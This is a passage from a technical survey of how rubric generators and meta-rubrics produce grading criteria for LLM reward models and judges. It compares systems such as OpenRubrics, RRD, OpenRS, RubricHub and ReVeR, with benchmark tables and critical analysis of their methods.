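| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.1% | 10.5% | 46.3% |
| Rubric from the document | 41.5% | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The rubrics helped most on IFEval, but on HealthBench they did worse than no rubric. Gunjal's team, however, found that rubrics helped on HealthBench, where their policy scored 35.9% with reference-based rubrics and 23.9% with a judge's overall score. They had trained on HealthBench questions and used a different judge, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

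### Sample answers

A reference answer shows what one good response contains, but not how responses tend to go wrong. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues have the generator look for ways in which candidate answers fail and turn them into checklist criteria. If a user asks for a product description of at most 100 words that avoids the word "premium", and some candidates run to 180 words or use the banned word, the checklist would test for the length limit and the banned word. A short program can check either requirement more reliably than a language model can, and the researchers attach such a program to a criterion where possible.

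For reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), checklists were generated for 130,000 instructions. Language models and programs score answers against them, and the policy learns from the resulting rankings. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by 5.4% on FollowBench and 6.9% on InFoBench, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and by 6.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise by about three points.

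In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the rubric generator two answers and tell it which one is preferred. One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you," and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The generator wrote one hard rule, an explicit requirement that the sentence be negative. It also wrote what Liu's team call principles, although these apply only to this question. One requires the response to preserve the original meaning. Both answers satisfy the hard rule, but the rejected one changes the meaning. A generator could easily overlook the requirement to preserve meaning if it had not seen an answer that breaks it.

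A rubric can also favor the less preferred answer, so Liu's team filters the rubrics. The model that wrote the rubric rereads it with the two answers and predicts which one is preferred. If the prediction contradicts the recorded preference, the system discards the rubric. A later version of *OpenRubrics* extends this filter to ranked lists. For example, four ranked answers form six pairs, and the system keeps the rubric if the model predicts at least three of them correctly.

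This filter is lenient. An irrelevant rubric can pass because the model might have chosen the preferred answer without any rubric, and a rubric that left the model guessing would pass half the time on a single pair. A bad criterion can also pass alongside good ones because the filter tests the rubric as a whole. For the medical and science questions, the recorded preferences came from two reward models' rankings rather than from people, so a rubric that corrected a bias in those models could fail.

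Comparisons like these exist only for questions with ranked answers, so Liu's team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the surviving rubrics. In the later version, this model writes rubrics from the prompt alone. Together with a fine-tuned judge, it averaged 70.1% on tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without fine-tuning. Some of the 12.4-point gain may come from the fine-tuned judge rather than the rubrics.

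Even a simple criterion can help. In one test case, the prompt was for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs, and two judge models preferred an answer that broke this limit. A third judge, using a rubric that listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the shorter answer.

OpenRubrics and RLCF performed about equally well as training signals for the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored 79.5 on IFEval with OpenRubrics and 78.6 with RLCF. On InFoBench, it scored 83.0 with OpenRubrics and 84.1 with RLCF, although Liu and colleagues got 81.5 when they reran the RLCF model.

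### Finding missing criteria

A rubric written in one pass often contains broad criteria that most decent answers meet. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which splits such criteria into narrower ones.

The generator first reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes about seven criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Explains the treatment" might become separate criteria for the dose, the duration and the side effects. One filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model gave the better answer. Another removes criteria that overlap with existing ones.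 The process stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The assumption behind the first filter will not hold for every criterion. For example, if the weaker model gives a more concise answer, the filter may discard a sound criterion about length.

Shen's team justify the procedure with a bound on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. Let w be the vector of weights and μ the vector of edges, where a criterion's edge measures how far its verdicts lean towards the better answer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. The probability of a wrong choice is then at most exp(−Ξ/2), where

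$$\Xi = \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights, the same edge e and the same error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The expression becomes

$$\Xi = \frac{m e^2}{\sigma^2\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)}$$

Going from seven criteria to 20 nearly triples Ξ if the criteria's errors are independent, but raises it by only 9% if the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5. Because extra criteria help much less when their errors are correlated, RRD removes overlapping criteria. It also adjusts the weights so that a cluster of correlated criteria does not dominate the score.

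The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge on two benchmarks. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers, one correct and one with a subtle error. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) records which of two answers people preferred.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
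| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The judge performed worse than chance on JudgeBench when it used rubrics written from the question alone. Shen's team attributes this to generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, because two answers that meet the same broad criteria get the same score, and the judge prefers an answer only if its score is higher.

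The choice of sample answers affected accuracy more than the splitting did. With the same eight samples, splitting and filtering raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 66.8% to 70.0%. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, RRD with equal weights reached 57.4%, barely above the result without a rubric. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, so a sample from a stronger model such as Gemini may work as an unofficial reference answer.

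Shen's team also trained two small policies on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier methods. Each method supplies its own reward, so these percentages are weak evidence of which policy is better. Separate tests are more informative, and the RRD policies did best overall on both HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills.

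*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria by giving the generator different roles. In five separate calls, the generator writes criteria as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each call includes the question and one sample answer, and produces three to seven criteria with weights from 1 to 3.

One question asks for the investment strategies and operating history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. A generator with no assigned role wrote criteria that reward listing all the companies and describing each one, so an answer could score well with superficial summaries. The rubric from the five roles instead rewards saying that the request is impractical, narrowing the scope and avoiding claims nobody can verify.

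More calls also produce more criteria, so Fu's team ran a generator without roles five times as a control. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as both generator and judge. On RewardBench-2, where the judge must score the right answer above three wrong ones, accuracy was 40.3% with one call, 43.9% with five calls and 51.2% with five roles. On JudgeBench, the figures were 40.9%, 45.1% and 55.1%. Most of the gain came from the roles, though some of it may come from fewer ties, since repeated calls probably produce many near-duplicate criteria that cannot separate two answers. On JudgeBench, 55.1% is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance when choosing between two answers. With a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the five roles raised JudgeBench accuracy from 67.8% to 74.8%.

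A 3-billion-parameter policy scored 32.1% on HealthBench-Hard when trained with the five-role rubrics and 28.7% when trained with rubrics from a single call. Fu's team acknowledge that using the same roles for every question is a limitation, because a coding task and a moral dilemma call for different experts.

Fu's team delete only exact duplicates, because they see agreement between roles as a sign that a requirement is important. In RRD, by contrast, overlapping criteria distort the score. The bound above implies that agreement adds information only if the roles make different mistakes, but all five use the same underlying model. Fu's team did not compare their method with RRD.

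### What a better generator is worth

Gunjal's team used the same HealthBench test to compare rubric generators.

| Source of the rubrics | Reference answers | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | Not applicable | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | No | 31.9% |
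| Qwen-32B-Instruct | No | 31.1% |

Replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o recovered about half of the 3.5 points that o3-mini lost without reference answers. Model size alone does not reliably predict rubric quality, since rubrics from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than those from the 32-billion-parameter one.

The smaller gaps may be noise. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 35.9% run. That difference of 1.3 points is at least as large as the gap between the physicians and o3-mini with references, and as most of the gaps among the weaker generators, but it is smaller than the gain from the reference answers.

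The team also tried using the reference answers without a rubric. A judge compared each response with the reference and rated it from 1 to 10. The policy trained on these ratings scored 31.7%, about four points lower than the policy trained with criteria drawn from the same references.

### Criteria from research

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, but training on physicians' rubrics did not clearly produce the best results on it. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for rubrics based on web research.

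Their generator searches over several rounds, basing each new query on what earlier ones found. It collects facts, constraints and common errors, then turns them into equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. For a question about whether artificial turf with plastic microbeads can cause permanent lung damage, one rubric requires the answer to mention airborne particles of 1 to 100 micrometres and the fraction small enough to reach the air sacs of the lungs. A generator without search might require only a discussion of health risks.

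Mei's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics from several sources and kept the rest of the method the same. The benchmark-style rubrics were the criteria that came with existing datasets. In the last row, the policy wrote its own rubrics, and the scores are from the third round. The first three columns are research and search tasks, and the others are multiple-choice exams.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
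|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| Policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

Training with the benchmark-style rubrics did not produce the highest score in any column. But on ResearchQA, the one test whose criteria they included, only GPT-5's rubrics did better, by half a point. The larger differences are on LocalSearchBench and the exams, where the benchmark-style rubrics had no such advantage. The results show that matching a benchmark's criteria does not guarantee the best training signal, but they do not show that a mismatch is better.

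The sources also differ in style. GPT-5's rubrics average 24 criteria of about five words each, while the benchmark-style ones average nine criteria of about 27 words. In a separate test, Mei's team varied only rubric size. The policy averaged 48.7 on research tasks and 72.8 on exams with five to eight criteria, and 50.6 and 69.0 with 40 to 50. They describe the research scores as rising steadily with size, but the lowest, 45.4, came from rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria.

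### Cost and the limits of a reference answer

A rubric only has to be written once, since it can be reused for every answer to its question, but it has to be applied again each time the question appears in training. The table is based on 16 answers per question, as in Gunjal's experiments, and a separate verdict on each criterion.

| Method | What the generator reads besides the question | Criteria | Verdicts per question |
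|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Reference answer | 7.5 | 120 |
| Li and colleagues | Source document (it also writes the question) | 10.9 | 174 |
| Shen and colleagues | Eight sample answers | About 20 | 320 |
| Fu and colleagues | One sample answer, in each of five roles | 15 to 35 | 240 to 560 |
| Mei and colleagues, with GPT-5 | Search results | 24.4 | 390 |

Writing the rubric takes one model call in Gunjal's method and five in Fu's. RRD needs eight sample answers and checks each criterion against each answer, so 20 criteria require 160 verdicts, not counting those on rejected proposals. Grading with the finished rubric takes twice as many verdicts each time the question comes up in training.

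A small fine-tuned rubric generator is one way to avoid paying for a commercial model. The 8-billion-parameter generator and judge from OpenRubrics took 131 seconds to process 100 examples. JudgeLRM-7B, which writes no rubric, took 26 seconds, and judges that reason at length took 171 to 382 seconds.

Having the policy write its own rubrics also removes the need for an outside model, but too many rounds can make the policy worse. Mei's team deliberately continued to a fourth round with a 30-billion-parameter model, and its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7. They recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

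Reference answers are harder to replace, even though their errors make the reward less accurate. The judge is unlikely to detect these errors, because self-contained criteria are meant to work without a judge that has specialist knowledge.

A correct reference may be only one of several good answers. Gunjal tells the generator that the reference is "not necessarily exhaustive" and should serve only as guidance. But the bicarbonate rubric requires one particular formula, so a physician who reached a safe dose by another accepted method would fail an essential criterion. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the generator several references or by wording criteria to accept a range of answers. Scoring by similarity to a single reference makes the problem worse, which is probably why that reward did so badly on IFEval in Li's experiment.

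Sample answers make the rubric less dependent on one solution, but comparing them will not reveal an omission they all share, such as a safety warning missing from all eight. For creative requests, comparing samples may still be more useful than relying on a reference answer. A rubric based closely on one character sketch might reward its plot or setting, while the OpenRubrics criteria for the character description include sensory language and original expressions, which a very different sketch could also provide.

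## Using principles to write question-specific criteria

A principle such as "be factual" is of little use to a judge until someone works out what it requires for a particular question. For a question about returning electronics, it might require the answer to state the shop's 30-day limit. In several recent systems, a strong language model writes these specific criteria by following a meta-rubric, which is guidance on how to write rubrics. The judge scores answers against the resulting criteria, not the meta-rubric itself. Developers can then change the criteria by revising a page or two of principles instead of rewriting thousands of rubrics by hand.

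The generators in the previous section also followed general instructions, such as Gunjal's requirement that criteria be self-contained, but these mostly covered the form of the rubrics. The rubrics' content came from a reference answer, a document or sample answers. A meta-rubric can also describe a good answer, for example by requiring the most important point to come first.

### From two answers to one score

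*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, an Alibaba system that writes a new rubric for each pair of answers. Its general meta-rubric contains principles that apply to every subject. The researchers published a simplified version with about ten headings, including content accuracy, efficiency, empathy and a "surprise factor" for fresh angles and vivid metaphors. A domain meta-rubric adds principles for one area, such as code or creative writing. Both meta-rubrics stay fixed while the system judges answers, and the judge is a language model with no special training.

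A single prompt takes the judge through five steps:

1. Analyse the question, including its type and what the user wants.
2. Set red lines for the question: safety risks, instructions the answer must not break and facts it must get right.
3. Compare the two answers and list one to five decisive differences, without first imagining an ideal answer.
4. Turn the differences into criteria, using the meta-rubric as a pool of candidates.
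5. Compare the answers on each criterion and give a verdict from −2 to 2.

Each criterion also has a weight. If w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k the verdict on it, the score of answer i against answer j is a weighted average, which a program computes outside the judge:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

A positive score means that answer i is better. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A describes a safe method after a long introduction. Answer B starts with the method but recommends hot water, which can shrink wool. The judge might produce the following rubric:

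| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A against B |
|---|---|---|
| The method is safe for wool | 3 | 2 |
| The method comes before any background | 1 | −2 |
| The answer suggests testing on a hidden seam | 1 | 1 |

Answer A scores (6 − 2 + 1) / 5 = 1.0. The criterion about wool applies the general principle of accuracy to this question, and the criterion about the order of the answer applies the principle of efficiency.

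Dividing by the total weight can give a minor difference a higher score than a serious one. If two answers differ only in a minor point of style, the rubric may contain a single criterion with a low weight, and a verdict of 2 on it gives a score of 2, which is higher than A's score for avoiding a ruined jumper.

The published prompt partly makes up for this with a veto. If one answer crosses a red line and the other doesn't, the judge must give a verdict of 100 or −100. If the judge had treated the hot water as a factual red line, A would have scored 59.8, and B would have lost however good its style was. But a developer would have to cap such scores before using them in GRPO. If 15 answers score around 1 and a sixteenth scores −60, the standard deviation is so large that a one-point gap between two of the others becomes a gap of only 0.07 between their advantages.

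Some requirements need no comparison, such as a word limit, a required format or a unit test for code. OpenRS handles these with separate checks on each answer. Each check c returns φ_c = 1 if the answer passes and −1 if it fails, and the reward for answer i is

$$R_i = s_{i,\text{ref}} + \gamma \sum_{c} \phi_c(i)$$

where γ sets how much the checks count. The term s_{i,ref} compares the answer with one reference answer drawn at random from the same group, which saves comparing all 120 pairs among 16 answers. Each comparison has its own rubric, however, so two answers in a group can earn the same score for quite different things.

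The judge also compares each pair in both orders, and the system records a tie if the results conflict. During training, the share of ties rose from about 30% to 45%, probably because answers from the same policy resemble one another.

### Revising the principles

Experts wrote the first version of the general meta-rubric, and an automated search revised it. In each round, Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed 32 revised versions by adding, deleting or changing criteria. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, used each version to judge about 2,000 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. A version's score was the share of pairs on which the larger model's judgment matched the human preference. The four best versions went into the next round.

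The model that proposes the edits receives only these scores, never the pairs, so it can't write rules for particular examples. Jia's team also trains it on the scores with a modified form of GRPO. Most edits make the meta-rubric worse, and ordinary GRPO would reward an edit for doing less damage than the others, so the team updates the model only on the best four edits in each round. In their comparison, a model without this training soon stopped finding improvements, and ordinary GRPO gave unstable results.

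An accuracy of 85% measured on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so some of the small gains during the search were probably luck. The overall improvement was not luck, since accuracy on RewardBench-2, which shares no pairs with the search, rose from 85.4% with the experts' version to 90.7% with the revised one.

People revise the domain meta-rubrics because repeating the search for every domain would take too many resources. They look for systematic disagreements with human labels, and experts approve each change. The researchers used this procedure for the Chinese part of PPE, which covers more than 40 kinds of request, from medical questions to casual chat. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, about 17 more correct verdicts out of roughly 1,200. They found no benefit on the other benchmarks, where the standards are more objective.

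### What adaptation contributes

OpenRS with Qwen3-235B-A22B as judge also scored 91.6% on JudgeBench and 93.0% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style. The best open reward model in the comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 80.0% and 92.8%. OpenRS used a much larger model, so a comparison on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, is fairer. On that base, OpenRS averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks without any training, while Skywork's model averaged 77.6% after training on 26 million preference pairs. But OpenRS did worse on two of the four, RewardBench-2 and the Chinese part of PPE. On RewardBench-2's tests of precise instructions, it was right only 26.9% of the time, compared with 49.1% for Skywork's model, perhaps because a small judge can write a sensible criterion and still fail to check it.

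Jia and colleagues also removed parts of OpenRS one at a time, using the large judge.

| Version | RewardBench-2 | PPE (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No explicit list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Each answer scored separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Experts' original meta-rubric | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Hiding the answers from the judge while it wrote its criteria lowered its score by 4.5 points on RewardBench-2 and 6.8 on PPE. Going back to the original principles lowered the scores slightly more, so the wording of the principles mattered at least as much as fitting the criteria to the answers.

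Every version in the table writes new criteria for the case. None has the judge apply the general principles unchanged or grade without a rubric, so the table shows the value of looking at the answers but not the value of turning principles into specific criteria. The missing comparison matters because Roy's team, in the audit described earlier, found that strong judges did about as well with no rubric as with a good list of general criteria.

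For training, the researchers kept the policy and the data the same and changed only the reward.

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward model | OpenRS, answers scored separately | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

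Most of the average gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. On the other four benchmarks, OpenRS gained about one point on average. These results come from a single policy model. The judge alone needed 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step.

The researchers also noticed that the policy trained with OpenRS took clearer stances and wrote with more emotion. They suggest that this could be a new ability emerging from training, like the self-correction that DeepSeek saw in its reasoning models. A simpler explanation is that the meta-rubric rewards empathy and vivid metaphors, so the policy learned to produce them. The policy's score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by a point.

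### A judge that writes its own principles

OpenRS sets its principles before judging starts, whereas in Self-Principled Critique Tuning, a method from DeepSeek, the judge writes them during judging. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles for them, critiques the answers under those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. These principles apply only to the case at hand, so they are question-specific criteria.

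A preliminary experiment showed why the judge needs training. The researchers tested two models as judges without principles, with principles each model wrote for itself, and with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep only those that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict.

| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
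| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

The models' own principles made almost no difference, except that Gemma improved on difficult chat. The filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter used the correct verdict, which a judge doesn't have in practice. The result shows that GPT-4o sometimes writes useful principles, but not that it can identify them.

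Training has two stages, and both start from questions with known preferences. In the first stage, the judge writes several sets of principles and critiques for each question. The researchers discard the sets that lead to the wrong verdict, along with questions on which every attempt succeeds, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. For difficult questions, they also try telling the judge which answer is best, but it then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

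The second stage uses GRPO. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best answer a strictly higher score than all the others, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, its score must match the known score exactly. The reward depends only on the scores, so a judge that writes irrelevant principles but still picks the best answer receives the full reward.

In use, the judge can repeat the whole process with the answers in a different order each time and add up the scores. With 32 repetitions, an answer's total ranges from 32 to 320, allowing much finer distinctions than a scale from 1 to 10. A separate model, trained to recognise sound principles and critiques, guides how the scores are combined. According to Liu and colleagues, repeated sampling from the 27-billion-parameter judge could improve accuracy more than switching to a larger model of up to 671 billion parameters.

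When Jia and colleagues ran DeepSeek's judge on the Chinese part of PPE, it scored 71.1%, or 72.2% with the model that guides the vote. OpenRS scored 78.4% using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a judge of similar size. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a newer model, so the gap doesn't show that fixed principles work better than improvised ones.

### Merging rubrics and making them harder

Both of these systems write criteria during judging. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes them in advance, for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The generator reads a question, a reference response and a set of "meta-principles" under four headings: consistency and alignment, structure and scope, clarity and quality, and reasoning and evaluability. Judging by the headings, the principles mostly describe a good rubric, whereas the OpenRS meta-rubric mostly describes a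 good answer.

Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write a rubric for the same question. A model then follows another prompt to merge the rubrics, removing repeated criteria and resolving conflicts. Models from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes than Fu's five roles, which all relied on one model.

A merged rubric may still give nearly full marks to every good answer, which leaves a strong policy with little to learn. The generator therefore reads two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle an edge case in linear time. With the final rubrics, even Qwen3-235B earns only about 60% of the available credit on average. One weakness is that the earlier rubric picks the two answers, so if it overrates long answers, the new criteria may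 reward length even more.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 30,000 answers that scored well on these rubrics, then used the rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8% to 69.3%, ahead of the 67.2% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025. But the researchers ran reinforcement learning separately for each of the five domains, so they were comparing a model specialized in medicine with a general model.

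A more direct test used the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The same base model scored 47.7% on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1% after training with new rubrics that Li and colleagues wrote for the same questions. The questions can't explain this large gain. However, the new rubrics also involved newer generators, more criteria, merging and the extra difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the meta-principles contributed.

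### Hard rules before graded principles

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a system whose rubric generator reads only the user's instruction. Liu and Wang worry that criteria based on sample answers can miss a requirement that all the samples meet or all of them break. The generator's prompt acts as a meta-rubric. Each criterion must follow from the task, leave room for quite different good answers, still be useful for unseen answers, capture a real success or failure, and not repeat another criterion.

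Each criterion is either a hard rule, such as a word limit, or a principle, such as a useful level of detail. As in OpenRubrics, a "principle" here belongs to one question. The judge scores each answer separately, giving 0 or 1 for a hard rule and 0 to 100 for a principle, and it can run short programs to count words or letters. If an answer meets h hard rules and its average score on the principles is p̄, its total is

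$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The principles together can add at most 100/101, which is less than one hard rule adds. An answer that meets more hard rules therefore always scores higher, and the principles only break ties.

In one test case, a user asks for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation. The reply must contain the letter p at least 15 times and avoid two words. The rubric has four hard rules and one principle. Neither of the two answers names a college, so both fail that rule. The first contains 16 p's, meets the other three rules and gets 10 out of 100 on the principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101 = 3.10. The second contains 13 p's and scores 2.00. Experts also preferred the first answer.

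This order prevents the problem in the bicarbonate example, where an answer with the wrong dose lost only 19% of the credit. But it treats all hard rules as equally important. A third answer that recommended a suitable college but had only 13 p's would also meet three of the four hard rules, so the choice between it and an answer without a college would depend on the principle.

Such ties are common. Both answers met the same number of hard rules in 41–42% of the benchmark pairs, and in these cases the average principle score favoured the preferred answer 58–59% of the time, only a little better than chance. On the instruction-following prompts in RubricBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts, the judge was right 76% of the time when hard rules determined the result and 43% when principles did. Ranking the hard rules first makes sense given these figures, but the principles add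 little.

The generator and judge each have only 4 billion parameters and were trained to imitate a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model wrote a rubric and scored two answers without being shown which one people preferred. The researchers kept the example if the preferred answer scored higher, which happened 73% of the time. The resulting system averaged 68.1% on 11 tests of choosing the better answer, compared with 66.3% for the best competing rubric-based system, which has 8 billion parameters. When used as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter system raised the average score on tests of instruction following and general requests from 53.9 to 56.6, while the OpenRubrics reward model raised it to 55.1.

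### What developers of large models disclose

Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production models whose technical reports suggest the use of rubric-like criteria. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has core, prescriptive and human-annotated rubrics, which combine standing rules with criteria that people wrote.

The survey gives a little more detail on two of the others. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's developers report using reinforcement learning data guided by rubrics and a judge that writes out its evaluation. The survey doesn't establish a connection between this judge and Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which the same company developed. GLM-5's developers list criteria for chat and role-playing data: instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. These criteria apply to a whole type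 of conversation and may be used to select training examples as well as to reward answers.

Shan and Shao point out that companies often document these practices only partly. The survey shows that rubrics are used in production, but not how a general principle becomes a criterion in these models or how much it affects their behaviour.

### Principles as a prior

The survey's notation for a rubric's scope also describes the step from principle to criterion. The principles act as a prior, P(R), a probability distribution over possible rubrics. Seeing the question x changes it to P(R|x), and the rubric for that question is a draw from this new distribution. A question about wool makes criteria about shrinkage likely and criteria about code very unlikely. Ideally, the reward for an answer y would be its average score over all the rubrics that could reasonably apply:

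$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R|x)}\left[\,r_R(x,y)\,\right]$$

Here r_R is the reward under one rubric. Most systems use a single rubric for each question instead. Shan and Shao compare a policy that exploits the wording of that rubric to a statistical model that overfits one sample. They hypothesize that averaging over several plausible rubrics would make such exploitation harder, but this still needs testing.

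DeepSeek's judge comes close to this average, because it writes new principles for each repetition and adds up the scores. But some of the benefit of repetition comes from averaging out random errors in the verdicts, which works even if the criteria never change. ReVeR's design uses only one rubric per question, and its average accuracy still rose from 68.1% to 73.5% when its judge scored each answer five times.

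The account is looser than the notation suggests. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R|x) = \frac{P(x|R)\,P(R)}{P(x)}$$

The likelihood, P(x|R), is the probability of the question if R were the right rubric. A typical rubric generator writes a rubric directly from the question and the guidance, without calculating this likelihood. Shan and Shao acknowledge that exact Bayesian guarantees would need explicit priors, likelihoods, observations and calibrated uncertainty, and that most of the systems they survey don't provide them. They consider EvoLM, which revises its rubrics during training, a closer fit. It treats pairs of answers as observations, and the score gap between the better and the worse answer serves roughly as a likelihood.

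OpenRS fits this notation less well. It tests its principles against the 2,000 human preferences, but it keeps the most accurate versions rather than assigning them probabilities. Its criteria also depend on the two answers, whereas P(R|x) depends only on the question. The notation doesn't guarantee that a generated rubric follows from the principles.

### What gets lost, and who checks

A rubric generator can leave out a requirement. Liu and Wang compared ReVeR's rubrics with the expert rubrics in RubricBench and found that ReVeR's covered 47% of the experts' criteria on instruction-following prompts and 31% on chat prompts, more than those of two rival systems.

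The researchers then trained the generator further, with a reward of 1 whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but coverage of the experts' criteria fell to 39% and 27%. The criteria that disappeared included explicit instructions, such as writing entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters, while vaguer ones about accuracy and practical value became more common. The reward explains this change, because a rule about Spanish can't separate two answers that are both in Spanish, and the generator gets no reward for a tie. A graded principle nearly always separates them. The rule about Spanish would still matter in training, where the policy might produce an answer in English. Strict matching may also account for some of the drop in coverage. For the question "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step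 structure. The original generator's criterion that the answer be organised and easy to follow counted as a match, but the retrained generator's criterion that it be clear and organised enough to follow did not.

A generator can also invent a requirement. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM, one of the rival systems, wrote a hard rule that the answer must multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user had mentioned no annual amount. Its judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% interest and miscalculated the total. The experts wanted the answer to ask for the missing rate. ReVeR's rubric allowed an answer either to ask or to state its assumptions, so the answer that assumed 3% broke a hard rule only because its arithmetic was wrong. If it had given the correct figure of about $291,000, the two answers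 would have tied on the hard rules.

In OpenRS, the priorities could also shift, because the judge decides how important each difference is after seeing both answers. It may form a preference first and then choose criteria that justify it. Jia and colleagues concede that listing the differences first reduces this risk but can't remove it. A developer can inspect every criterion, weight and verdict, but this record doesn't prove that the criteria determined the outcome.

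The four systems check their criteria in different ways.

| System | Criteria written for | Check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS | One pair of answers | Human preferences test the meta-rubric, and experts approve changes for each domain |
| Self-Principled Critique Tuning | One set of answers | Known preferences test the verdict in training, and a separate model guides the vote |
| RubricHub | One question | A model merges the criteria of several generators |
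| ReVeR | One question | Known preferences filter the training examples |

Most of these checks test whether the judge picks the right answer, but a rubric can lead the judge to the right answer without being faithful to the principles or the instruction. Experts look at ambiguous failures when they revise OpenRS's domain principles, but OpenRS writes far too many rubrics during training for people to read them all, and RubricHub has about 110,000. People could still check a random sample for requirements that are missing or have no basis in the question. ReVeR's comparison with expert rubrics is similar, and it showed that coverage had fallen even though accuracy had risen by one point.

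## From the grader's verdicts to a training signal

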